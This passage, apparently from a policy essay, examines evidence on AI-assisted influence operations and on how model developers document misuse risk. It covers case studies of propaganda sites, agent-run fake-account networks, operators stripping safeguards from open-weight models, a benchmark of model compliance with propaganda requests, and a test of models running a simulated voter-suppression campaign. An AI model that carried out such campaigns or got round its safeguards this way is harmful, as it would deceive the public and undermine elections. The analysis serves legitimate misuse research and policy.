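They also found that the articles covered a broader mix of topics. A statistical model divided the content of each article among 28 topics, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the result:

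H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article entirely about one topic scores 0, and one split evenly between two scores 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, or by about 55%. However, this measures how mixed each article is, not how many subjects the site covers. A site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score 0. The change in sources is better evidence of breadth. With the model, DC Weekly could take a Fox News report or a Russian-language bulletin and give it the slant it wanted, while before it could only copy articles that already had that slant.

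To test persuasiveness, Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance. Readers also found the site equally credible in both periods.

This study is the best evidence that AI lets propagandists publish more without losing quality, which is part of premise 3. It covers a single site with no comparison group, and the operators may have changed something else in the same week, such as their staff or budget. It also has no figures for how many people read the extra articles.

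The case fits premise 2 badly. DC Weekly was limited by a shortage of suitable articles to copy. The cost of writing can't have been the limit, because copying an article costs almost nothing. The site's operators made up its most successful story, that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted, and it isn't clear how much the AI-written filler around them helped.

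### Who sees the posts

Most other operations have struggled to find an audience. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine campaigns for Graphika, a company that investigates online networks. They concluded that AI had made campaigns faster and larger, but quality remained low and few genuine users engaged with the content. They considered it largely overstated to expect AI to make operations more sophisticated, an expectation they trace to the 2023 predictions.

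Some influence operations that used AI made basic mistakes. A network probably based in China used AI to summarise and translate articles from the state broadcaster CGTN for 11 websites. The websites hid the source, but some of their pictures still had the CGTN logo on them. Another network used ChatGPT to write both posts and the comments on them, and repeated its campaigns every week, sometimes with identical comments. Its accounts argued both for and against China, so a contractor with several clients was probably running them.

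Some of Graphika's evidence suggests a larger audience. One of the nine campaigns, a group of YouTube channels promoting China, had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discount these numbers because the videos attracted few genuine comments. Their suspicion is reasonable, but many people watch videos without commenting. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also report that the French government agency VIGINUM considered the Russian operation behind CopyCop highly visible, despite minimal engagement with its posts. Likes and replies don't count people who read a story without reacting or hear it later from someone else.

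A Russian network called Rybar used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments, which accounts on X and Telegram then posted. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that some of these posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. It thought the popularity of the accounts was the main reason. The comparison isn't a true experiment, because the operators may have given their best comments to their biggest accounts. But wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between comments that the same model wrote at the same time.

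Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, made the same point two years earlier, saying that AI increases volume and improves translation but doesn't help with distribution, which is the main difficulty (Michigan Public, 2024).

### Invented journalists in real publications

An operator without a popular account can reach readers by placing articles in outlets that already have an audience. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian operation, probably run by a contractor, that did this using seven invented journalists. Antoniuk reports that the operation placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One of the outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

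*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes a more careful process than any in Graphika's report. The operators gave ChatGPT a draft and a publication's submission guidelines and asked whether the draft met them. They approved the suggested changes, then asked for a covering email to the editor. Some of the supposed journalists had social media profiles, so an editor who looked up the name would find a plausible person with earlier articles.

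One propaganda column appeared in the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. The publisher did not check who had written it because it came through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. He thought the column was thoughtful and right for his readers, and he may have been correct, since propaganda isn't always false.

The quality of the text probably did matter here, because an editor had to like it. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, a researcher on the DC Weekly study, said in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. This supports premise 3 more strongly than any count of posts does, though a publication's follower count doesn't measure how many people read an article.

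This case still isn't strong support for premise 2. A hundred articles in 15 months is fewer than seven a month, and a contractor could have afforded a ghostwriter. Finding someone who wrote good English and kept quiet would have been harder. Earlier Russian fronts failed because their freelancers looked into who was employing them. Using ChatGPT avoided that risk, but it also gave OpenAI a record of what the operators were doing.

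The other operation in the October report was Russian and had the widest reach of any OpenAI had come across. According to NPR, its operatives said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement collaborated with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera supporters from entering the country.

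AI produced only a minority of the material for this operation. The operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in some of them claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI wrote that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier.

### Larger and more automated campaigns

Other evidence suggests that AI now adds more than convenience. In September 2026, Anthropic published its findings on misuse of its model Claude since the previous December. In discussing cyberattacks, Anthropic says it looks for uplift, or gains from using AI, in speed, scale and depth. For influence operations, it uses the Breakout Scale to rate how far the content spread, from one (content that stays within a single community on one platform) to six.

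| Operation | What Claude helped to produce | How it reached people | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily news content | An FM radio station, Telegram channels and local news outlets | 4 |
| Three accounts linked to Iranian state institutions | Campaign plans, manuals and posts in six languages | Iranian messaging platforms and international social media | 3 |
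| One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | 3 |
| A French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | About 70 fake news sites and more than 300 X accounts | 2 |
| A Turkish technology company, targeting Malaysia | Software for running fake accounts, and rewritten news | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | 2 |

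The French agency published nearly 9,000 articles and got almost no response, while the Russian operation had a radio station and reached the highest category in the table. The categories reflect the number of platforms as well as the size of the audience, so an operation rated 3 can still have reached very few people. Anthropic found no evidence that the Bangladeshi videos spread beyond the accounts that posted them. It also stopped several operations before they could build an audience, which partly explains their low ratings.

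The gains in scale are easier to believe. One person in Bangladesh ran the equivalent of a small newsroom, using a program that requested fake stories from Claude in fixed batches. A cheap freelancer might charge $5 a page, and at that rate the French agency's articles would have cost about $45,000. A paying client could probably have afforded that, but finding writers in 20 languages who would slant the news as instructed would have taken far longer than using AI. Anthropic doesn't provide before-and-after figures for these operations, so the increase in output due to AI is harder to estimate than for DC Weekly.

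AI seems to offer influence operations something new in how deeply they can engage individual people. Mina reports that one operator gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate him. People who thought they were talking to the activist were talking to an AI-assisted impostor, and according to Anthropic, some of them were his contacts inside Iran. The operation needed only a few people to reply, and they already trusted the activist.

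AI agents could run fake accounts as well as write the posts. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, *New York Times*, September 18, 2026) reports that Iran, China and groups in Israel built agents from Chinese open-weight models. Hundreds of these agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with posts, with very little human involvement. In most cases, the operators had turned off the models' safeguards. The report's sources, security researchers and unnamed US officials, believed that the Chinese and Iranian campaigns had state backing and traced two Israeli ones to private companies.

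The fuller text, republished by ChinaTechNews as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), says that nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian accounts, which posed as ordinary Americans in major cities. One of the Israeli companies used agents to create thousands of accounts that commented on Israel's forthcoming election, some for Benjamin Netanyahu and some against him.

These campaigns matter more than another fall in the price of text because, as earlier sections found, opening and maintaining accounts is the bigger expense. They were also new. In November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of anyone using AI to run large tailored campaigns, only leaked documents in which a Chinese company, GoLaxy, claimed to do so.

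For now, the agents don't seem to have solved the problem of distribution. Officials and researchers called the campaigns crude, and US intelligence and the platforms noticed them. Some of the 80,000 followers may have been fake. Russia's Internet Research Agency reached a far larger audience in 2016 without language models. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, it had 400 staff and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, and its content reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. That estimate includes people who may have seen only one post, so it isn't directly comparable with the 80,000 followers.

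### Whether anyone built a model

None of these operations is known to have pretrained a model. DC Weekly used a model from OpenAI. The agent campaigns used models that Chinese companies had already released. Chinese law enforcement, whose plans OpenAI found in a user's ChatGPT account, also ran existing models, most of them Chinese, on its own computers.

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, apparently runs modified copies of Llama 3. It had more reason than most to want its own model, because by 2025 it was setting up hundreds of websites, and a model with its safeguards removed is useful to a network that publishes lies about Western leaders. Wack and colleagues link DC Weekly to later fake news sites that used the same methods, and cite Recorded Future's research on CopyCop for those sites' use of AI. If all these sites belong to one network, its operators relied on a monitored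 service in 2023 and had switched to open weights by 2025.

In August 2026, Icard and colleagues published rewriting tests that pointed to Llama 3 and Mistral. These results are independent evidence that CopyCop used ready-made models. Such tests can suggest a model family, but not who modified a particular copy or whose computer it ran on.

In the same study, Icard and colleagues compared CopyCop's model-written articles with 2,385 that French journalists had written over the same 12 months. About 11% of the sentences in CopyCop's articles contained quotations, compared with 32% in the journalists' articles. Nearly 10% of CopyCop's articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the journalists'. CopyCop's language was also vaguer and more negative. Some of this was deliberate, since the leaked instructions told the model not to mention other media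 and to condemn the French president, and a better model would have followed those instructions more closely.

Some operators copy articles instead of generating them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. The operators credited one, apparently from Cambridge University Press, to the wrong professor. The cost of producing text did not constrain these operators, who registered the site in February 2025, when free models could easily have written every article on it.

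This evidence goes against the simplest version of the argument, in which a paper makes training cheaper and a propagandist then trains a model. Cheaper training could still have helped these operations indirectly, by making it easier for Meta, Mistral or the Chinese companies to release the models that the operations downloaded. A state that had secretly trained its own model would be hard to spot, but under the cost model it would have little reason to train one.

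### What investigators miss

OpenAI's Chinese case shows how much an AI company misses by seeing only the misuse of its own services. The user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and it refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports described a much larger effort, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. If the user had edited the reports with a local model, OpenAI would probably not have learned what they contained.

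The refusal therefore doesn't seem to have prevented the campaign. The operators already had other models and plenty of staff. OpenAI's access gave the public information about the campaign, and open-weight models remove that source even when they don't help an operator write.

Outside researchers' samples are biased in a different way, because these researchers find operations through the operators' mistakes. Suppose there are 100 operations, half of them crude and half polished, and investigators catch 80% of the crude ones but only 10% of the polished ones. They will find 40 crude operations and 5 polished ones, and report that 89% of AI propaganda is crude. Researchers identified DC Weekly and CopyCop from leaked instructions that a more careful operator would have removed. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy call their cases a representative sample of documented operations, which may be true, but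 that doesn't make the cases representative of all operations.

This weakens the finding about quality more than the finding about reach. An operation can hide its use of AI, but the platform it runs on can see when its audience is very large. A well-written campaign that nobody has discovered probably exists, but an undiscovered campaign with tens of millions of followers is much less likely, unless it works through outlets people already trust, as the invented journalists did.

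Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones, so a typical operation may be smaller than those in the table. AI companies benefit from showing that they catch abuse, and firms such as Graphika and Recorded Future sell the kind of analysis they publish. Operators exaggerate too, as the Russian reports to superiors show, so independent evidence like the Peruvian news story is more valuable than an operator's own figures.

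### How persuasive is the text?

AI propaganda can persuade people who read it. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 8,221 American adults in December 2021. The researchers took six articles from covert Iranian and Russian campaigns and had GPT-3 write three new ones on each topic. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from the original article, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects to imitate.

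Participants read articles on two of the topics and said whether they agreed with the main claims, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. They also gave their opinions on the other four topics without reading articles about them, and these answers served as the control.

| What participants read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
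| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from prompts that a fluent English speaker had edited | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The most persuasive GPT-3 article on each topic, from edited prompts | 52.7% |

The commonly quoted increase from 24.4% to 43.5% shows that propaganda can persuade, but it doesn't measure the uplift from AI, because the propagandists already had articles that did better. GPT-3's articles scored 3.9 percentage points below those, and a little human help removed most of the gap. The 52.7% figure is inflated because the researchers picked the most persuasive articles after seeing how participants responded. To make the same selection, a propagandist would have to test each version on real people first.

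Participants also gave their answers immediately after reading an article the researchers had given them. They were probably easier to persuade about Saudi Arabia and the border wall than they would be about abortion or immigration, because few can have had firm views on the subject. The researchers told them afterwards that the articles came from propaganda sources, so the study could not show how long the effect would have lasted.

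How much AI adds to a propaganda site's influence depends on whether more articles bring in more readers. Suppose a site publishes 100 human-written articles a week and each gets 50 readers. If 23% of readers change their minds, as with the original propaganda, the site persuades 1,150 people. Now suppose the site switches to AI, its output grows by the same proportion as DC Weekly's did, to 240 articles, and the articles have GPT-3's effect of 19.1 percentage points. If each article still gets 50 readers, the site persuades about 2,290 people, twice as many as before. But if the site's total readership stays at 5,000, it persuades 955, slightly fewer than before.

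The large improvements in models since GPT-3 may not have made their articles much more persuasive. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested messages from 24 models on about 26,000 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Once a model could write coherently and stay on topic, extra size made little difference. Small models that can do this have been free for years, so a propagandist writing single messages would gain little from cheaper pretraining of large models.

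In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues studied nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that talking to a model changed people's opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a short message from it. Fine-tuning for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, far more than tailoring the conversation to the individual did. With this training, a version of Llama with 8 billion weights became about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a leading closed model of 2024. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

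This is the most worrying of the experimental results for a paper on cheaper training, because a small group can already afford fine-tuning, and here fine-tuning gave a free model an ability that the operator would otherwise have had to get from a monitored service. Making fine-tuning even cheaper would still save the operator little, for the reasons given in the section on marginal risk. Publishing a model already fine-tuned this way could matter much more, because an operator could use it without doing any research.

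The participants in these experiments, however, had agreed to have a political conversation and were paid for it, whereas a propagandist has to find people who will talk to a stranger about politics. The cases of dating apps and the impersonated activist show that people do talk to AI personas when they have another reason to, such as loneliness or trust in someone they know.

### Is there any demand for more misinformation?

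Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. Anyone who wants misinformation can already find more than they could read. Most people see very little of it because they get their news from a few familiar sources, and a small minority who actively look for it account for much of what people consume. On this view, attention and demand limit how much misinformation people read, so producing more doesn't mean that they will read more. Making it more realistic doesn't make it much more effective either, because a real photograph with a false caption already works well enough.

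Much of the evidence above fits this argument. The French agency published nearly 9,000 articles online, and hardly anyone responded. Rybar's comments did well only on accounts that people already followed. Meta concluded after the 2024 elections that the effect of AI had been "modest and limited in scope".

The argument is weaker when propaganda reaches people through sources they already use. Readers of the Port St. Joe Star received a column of Iranian propaganda with their local newspaper, without looking for misinformation. Search engines and chatbots could similarly expose people to propaganda if they draw on pages that almost nobody visits directly. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy warn that mass-produced content could contaminate language models, although none of their nine cases demonstrates this.

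An influence operation also does not always need a large audience. The Peruvian operation got a reaction from a politician through one school event and a news report. The people who impersonated the Iranian activist needed to reach only his contacts. An operation that aims to distract can succeed without persuading anyone if it fills the replies to a journalist's posts with enough noise.

Simon, Altay and Mercier are probably right about bulk text, the kind that cheaper models make easiest to produce. Their argument applies less well to carefully placed articles and private conversations, which depend on fluency and knowledge of the target. Operators have already used existing models for both, so neither requires a new one.

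DiResta wrote in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026) that AI can improve the quantity and quality of influence campaigns, but that it was still an open question whether AI-assisted campaigns influence public opinion. Some US officials told the *New York Times* that they feared agent campaigns aimed at voters before the November midterm elections. The *Times* report and OpenAI's both came out before the vote, and neither measured whether any campaign had changed how people intended to vote.

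## Documenting misuse risk in papers and model cards

Premise 5 is that the way authors publish can change how much harm follows. Their mildest option is to publish everything and document how people might misuse it.

Researchers and developers document misuse risk in impact statements, model cards and system cards. An impact statement is a short passage in a research paper about the good and bad effects the work could have. Its readers are mostly reviewers and other researchers, but writing one could also persuade the authors to withhold something. A model card accompanies a published model and lists its intended uses, the uses the developer advises against and some test results. It helps people who build on the model and gives a hosting company grounds for cutting off a customer who sends spam. A system card is longer and describes a product as users receive it, including the safeguards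 around the model. It may also report what the model can do without those safeguards.

### How papers on cheaper models justify publication

Some papers acknowledge a misuse risk without estimating its size. For example, *TiC-LM* (2025), which deals with training and updating models more efficiently, accepts that easier training increases the risk of disinformation. Other papers don't mention misuse. *Bit-by-Bit* (2026) says its method of storing weights in very few bits cuts the memory and computing that models need "by orders of magnitude", which will open powerful models to smaller organisations. The same savings would also reduce the hardware a spammer needs.

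Papers that do defend publication tend to use one of four arguments, and each depends on what the authors assume would happen otherwise.

In *AQLoRA*, Islam (2026) describes a way to fine-tune compressed models about 11% faster. Islam acknowledges that cheaper fine-tuning also makes harmful adaptation cheaper, but sees no risk beyond those of efficient fine-tuning in general. Islam is implicitly comparing the new method with the existing one, which is the right baseline for judging a single paper. The new method would save about $20 on a $200 fine-tuning run, and hardly any spam campaign would depend on that.

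*Cramming* (2022) could have used this argument, but it closes with a statement on reproducibility instead of one on impact. It showed that a language model trained for a day on one graphics card could score 78.6 on a set of language tests, compared with 80.9 for a fully trained BERT, a well-known model. The omission matters little, because models of this type learn to fill in missing words and are poorly suited to writing messages.

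**Better models are already available.** *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* (2026) explicitly argues that anyone who wants to cause harm can download something far stronger than its models, which were trained on Sudoku puzzles, simple mathematics problems and web text. This is clearly true of the models, but the paper also describes its contribution as methodological. The argument doesn't cover what happens if another developer applies the method to a much larger model, as happened with the Muon optimiser.

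The argument that a release gives spammers nothing new was weaker for *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the paper on a 20-billion-weight model from EleutherAI, a group that publishes open models. To the group's knowledge, the largest comparable models that anyone could download had 13 billion weights. The paper notes that the most aggressive AI developers already had better models, but only to argue that the release wouldn't speed up their research. Spammers couldn't use those private models, and their realistic alternative was GPT-3 through OpenAI's monitored service, so the release did offer them something new.

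EleutherAI's main argument was that wide access helps defenders. Its paper cites seven earlier works, made possible by public releases, on the limits and ethics of language models. It also argues that governments and large companies are far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm with a model. In *QLoRA* (2023), a paper on fine-tuning quantised models, Dettmers and colleagues make a similar argument. They call fine-tuning a "dual-use technology" but expect equal access to allow more independent analysis than leaving models with companies that don't release them.

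Both papers assume a baseline in which a few large organisations control the technology. Researchers do benefit from release, but much of the benefit concerns other problems, such as bias or private information in training data, and does not reduce spam. Some releases help both misuse and its detection. Meta's release of Llama 3 supplied the CopyCop network with a model, but it also helped Icard and colleagues trace the network's articles to that model. EleutherAI's point about governments is also weaker than it seems, since governments can download open models too.

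*Llama 2* (2023) cites Meta's acceptable use policy, which bans illegal uses, and sample code for filtering the model's inputs and outputs. An honest company could use the code to stop its chatbot giving out bad health advice, but a spammer who runs the model privately can leave it out. These measures make the release safer than it would be without them, but marginal risk is measured by comparing the release with no release at all.

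The first two arguments are the most convincing for papers on cheaper training, if the papers support them with figures. The other two would justify almost any release, because some researchers would always benefit and Meta or anyone else could always write a policy.

### What happened when a conference required impact statements

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering positive and negative consequences. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) collects the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, for example by stating that the requirement was "not applicable", which the conference allowed. The share was 24% among papers on optimisation, the field that includes training algorithms.

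The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, and some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on analysing the model's effects. But Ashurst and colleagues cite a small survey in which the vast majority of authors had spent under two hours on their statement. They also counted words related to "positive" and "negative" and found averages of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement. They call this a crude measure, and an author can indeed describe a benefit without using any such word.

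For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the statements, chosen at random, and sorted what they found into themes.

| Theme | Statements out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 90 |
| Effects on media, mostly misinformation | 18 |
| "Democratization", or making technology available to more people | 17 |
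| Recommendations that identify who should act | 72 |
| Recommendations that don't | 22 |

Authors mostly presented wider access as a benefit. Nanayakkara and colleagues quote one exception, a paper on image generation whose authors wrote that easier access could also make the technology easier to misuse. Some named a specific group or use, but others mentioned only a broad field such as healthcare, or wrote that the consequences would depend on the application. Several used the baseline argument without naming it. One team wrote that its method improved on existing capabilities and so was unlikely to help people misuse technology "already available to anyone".

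These results come from the requirement's first year, when authors had little guidance, and most of the papers did not involve language models. They still fairly indicate what a conference gets when it asks for a statement without setting a standard for it. In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that asked authors whether they had discussed potential negative impacts.

The checklist now comes with guidance, reprinted in *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026), that asks authors to point out any direct path to a harmful use. The guidance acknowledges that better generative models could help people make deepfakes for disinformation, but authors need not mention that a generic training algorithm could let people build deepfake models faster. This exemption could reasonably cover a paper whose only contribution is cheaper training.

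The exemption is sensible for most such papers, since no known influence operation has pretrained its own model. It fits fine-tuning papers less well, because fine-tuning methods can be misused more directly. Authors can also apply the exemption too broadly. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) states in its checklist that it has no immediate societal impact because it investigates language models and ways to improve their performance, but the guidance treats better performance as worth discussing.

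Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest three goals for a statement: getting researchers to reflect, changing what they study next, and reducing negligence, meaning the failure to foresee a risk. A paragraph written just before a deadline might prompt reflection and partly reduce negligence, but it is unlikely to change a project that is already finished.

### Measuring whether a model will write propaganda

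Developers and outside researchers can now test for some of the risks that impact statements only describe. For *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models from eight companies in July. They work for pattrn.ai, which monitors Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed media. Each week the company's software collects about a million articles and posts, picks out claims that would be harmful if widely believed, and drops any that a fact-checking model labels true. The researchers then ask each model to write social media content promoting each of 50 remaining claims, using four prompts that range from a plain request to one that gives the model the role of a news influencer.

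Another model grades the answers. An answer counts as compliance if it repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse. The main "integrity" score, 100 minus the compliance rate, ranged from 9.3 to 91.0. To check whether the cautious models were just avoiding politics, the researchers also tried 50 harmless claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics.

| Model | Complied | Made the claim worse | Flagged the claim as false or doubtful | Complied with harmless claims |
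|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% | 1.1% | 50.2% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2% | 0.5% | 80.8% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.3% | 0.7% | 74.4% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | 0.0% | 62.5% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.5% | 15.8% | 6.0% | 91% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.3% | 9.5% | 3.4% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | 90.7% | 62.2% | 3.7% | 96% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 has the best integrity score, but the last column shows that part of its lead comes from general caution about political posts. Ministral 14B treats propaganda and harmless facts almost alike. Size made little difference, since Mistral's 3-billion-weight model complied nearly as often as its 14-billion-weight one.

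Refusals can also reflect censorship. Quelle and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 18% of prompts involving accurate claims critical of China, compared with 96% for harmless claims. Moonshot blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China sent to Kimi K3, using a filter on its own servers. This filter would not affect someone running downloaded weights, so a score measured through a company's service may not apply to the copy that person runs.

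Musser's cost model gives a rough way to interpret the scores. In it, AI-written text saves money if more than about a sixth of the outputs are usable. An operator who sent plain requests to Haiku and paid someone to read every answer would fall below that threshold, while one who used Gemma would be far above it. The comparison overstates how much refusals cost, because software can discard most of them before anyone reads them. The operator could also switch to Gemma.

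The benchmark has other limits. It uses only English, and Quelle and colleagues expect models to comply more often in other languages. The grading model agreed with human graders 92.3% of the time. Most importantly, the test measures whether a model will write a post, not whether anyone would see or believe it.

### Testing a whole campaign

Anthropic included a broader test in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an online summary of the test, describes how the model had to run a campaign on simulated social media platforms with moderators and opponents. It tried to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting in one scenario and to inflame social divisions in the other. Each scenario had 70 success criteria.

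Anthropic tested versions of its models that had received less training to avoid harm. This version of Mythos Preview met 59.5% of the criteria on a voter suppression task and 42.1% on a polarisation task, compared with 54.4% and 33.7% for the earlier Opus 4.6. The finished Mythos Preview, which had the usual training, refused both tasks from the start and scored close to zero.

The score near zero is more relevant for a closed model, as long as its safeguards hold. Operators can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model of similar ability, so the higher score matters most there, and a developer who published only the refusal rate would leave it out.

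This test is closer to premise 3 than a count of generated posts is, because moderation can defeat the model. But the share of criteria met doesn't measure audience reach, and a campaign that meets 60% of them could still fail completely because of one missing step. Anthropic judged that the model still needed substantial human direction and could not manage networks of fake accounts effectively. The agent campaigns reported in September apparently needed much less direction, but they were also crude, so the two findings may not differ much.

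### How much developers disclose

Despite a few good tests, developers scored lower on openness in 2025 than in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information about their main models, and the average fell from 58 to about 40. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which revised many of its questions and added companies including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had disclosed before, such as the amount of computing AI21 Labs used for training.

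Publishing weights doesn't guarantee good documentation. Two developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are much more influential, averaged 30. Most companies published evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. They disclosed least about training data, computing, how people use the models and the effects of that use. Anyone testing premises 2 and 3 would most want information about use, which the developer of a downloadable model often doesn't have.

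### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some documentation from developers who put general-purpose models on the European market. These duties took effect in August 2025, and from August 2026 the European Commission can fine developers who break them. The basic rules require technical documentation for regulators, information for companies that build on the model, a policy on copyright and a public summary of the training data.

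The EU AI Act exempts developers who publish a model's weights and design under a free and open-source licence from preparing technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary, but neither has to discuss spam or disinformation. The exemption does not apply if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then also test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

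Kimi K2.5, at an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, falls below that threshold. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same amount of text, it would have used about 1.9 × 10²⁵ and crossed it. The small models that CopyCop apparently ran are far below it. These rules don't apply to a paper that describes a cheaper training method without releasing a model, so what most of the papers discussed here must document about misuse depends on the conferences.

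### Who can use the documents

Spammers can ignore these papers and model cards. A list of models that rarely refuse requests might even save them some time, though they could learn much the same by trying the models for an afternoon.

Documenting misuse risk lets other people act on it. A hosting company that knew Gemma 4 31B complied with 78% of propaganda requests and Kimi K3 with 25% could watch customers who use Gemma more closely. Repeated tests can also show a developer that a new model refuses less often than the last one. Quelle and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 complied 13.2% of the time, up from near 3% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Samples of a model's output would probably help email providers and social media platforms more than a paragraph about misuse, because they can use the samples to train filters.

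This reply is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Neither study of the NeurIPS statements examined whether a host, platform or later developer had changed anything because of one. A host also can't do much with a statement that a method might help bad actors.

A statement covering Kapoor and colleagues' six steps would be more useful and could be short. Researchers who develop a faster fine-tuning method could write that it cuts the cost of a run from $200 to $180, that spammers can already download models with the safeguards removed, and that the method should therefore add very little spam. They could also say what would prove them wrong, such as a sharp rise in the number of models fine-tuned for phishing after the method came out. The long statement in the GPT-3 paper was partly useful in this way. Its claim that misuse was limited by the supply of people who could write well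 was specific enough to test, and later evidence from bulk spam counts against it.

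## Staged release

A developer who doubts that a warning is enough can also release a model in stages, either from smaller versions to larger ones or from a few users to many, and look for misuse between stages. There is no standard interval between stages. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

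In a staged release, the developer plans to publish the whole model eventually rather than withhold it permanently. Evidence of misuse at one step can delay or cancel the next. This differs from a limited trial, in which a company lets a few customers try a product, mostly to find faults and gauge demand.

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-documented example of a staged release. In February, OpenAI published only the smallest version and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months. It did not call this a staged release until May.

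### When a delay helps

Suppose a model would enable $100,000 of fraud a month. Holding it back for six months prevents $600,000 of fraud, but after that the fraud goes ahead at the full rate. If email providers use the six months to build a filter that stops half of it, they prevent another $50,000 every month for as long as the filter works. Most of the benefit of staging therefore depends on what people do with the time. It needs four things:

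- **A harm that shows early.** If the small model writes too badly for any spammer to want it, months without misuse reveal little about the large one.
- **Someone watching.** The developer, or somebody who reports to it, has to be in a position to see the misuse.
- **A defence that people can build in the interval.** This could be a filter, a software fix or a change in platform rules.
- **No rival release.** The delay ends for everyone once another group publishes something as good.

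Giving more researchers early access means more people are watching for problems, but it also creates more chances for a leak. The weights of the image model Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its first hosted release.

### What OpenAI released and what it looked for

GPT-2 came in four sizes. The credibility scores in the table (out of 10) come from a Cornell University survey in which people rated text from the three larger versions.

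| Date in 2019 | Weights | Published alongside | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | Some of the code | – |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes | 6.07 |
| August 20 | 774 million | A model contract for sharing unreleased models | 6.72 |
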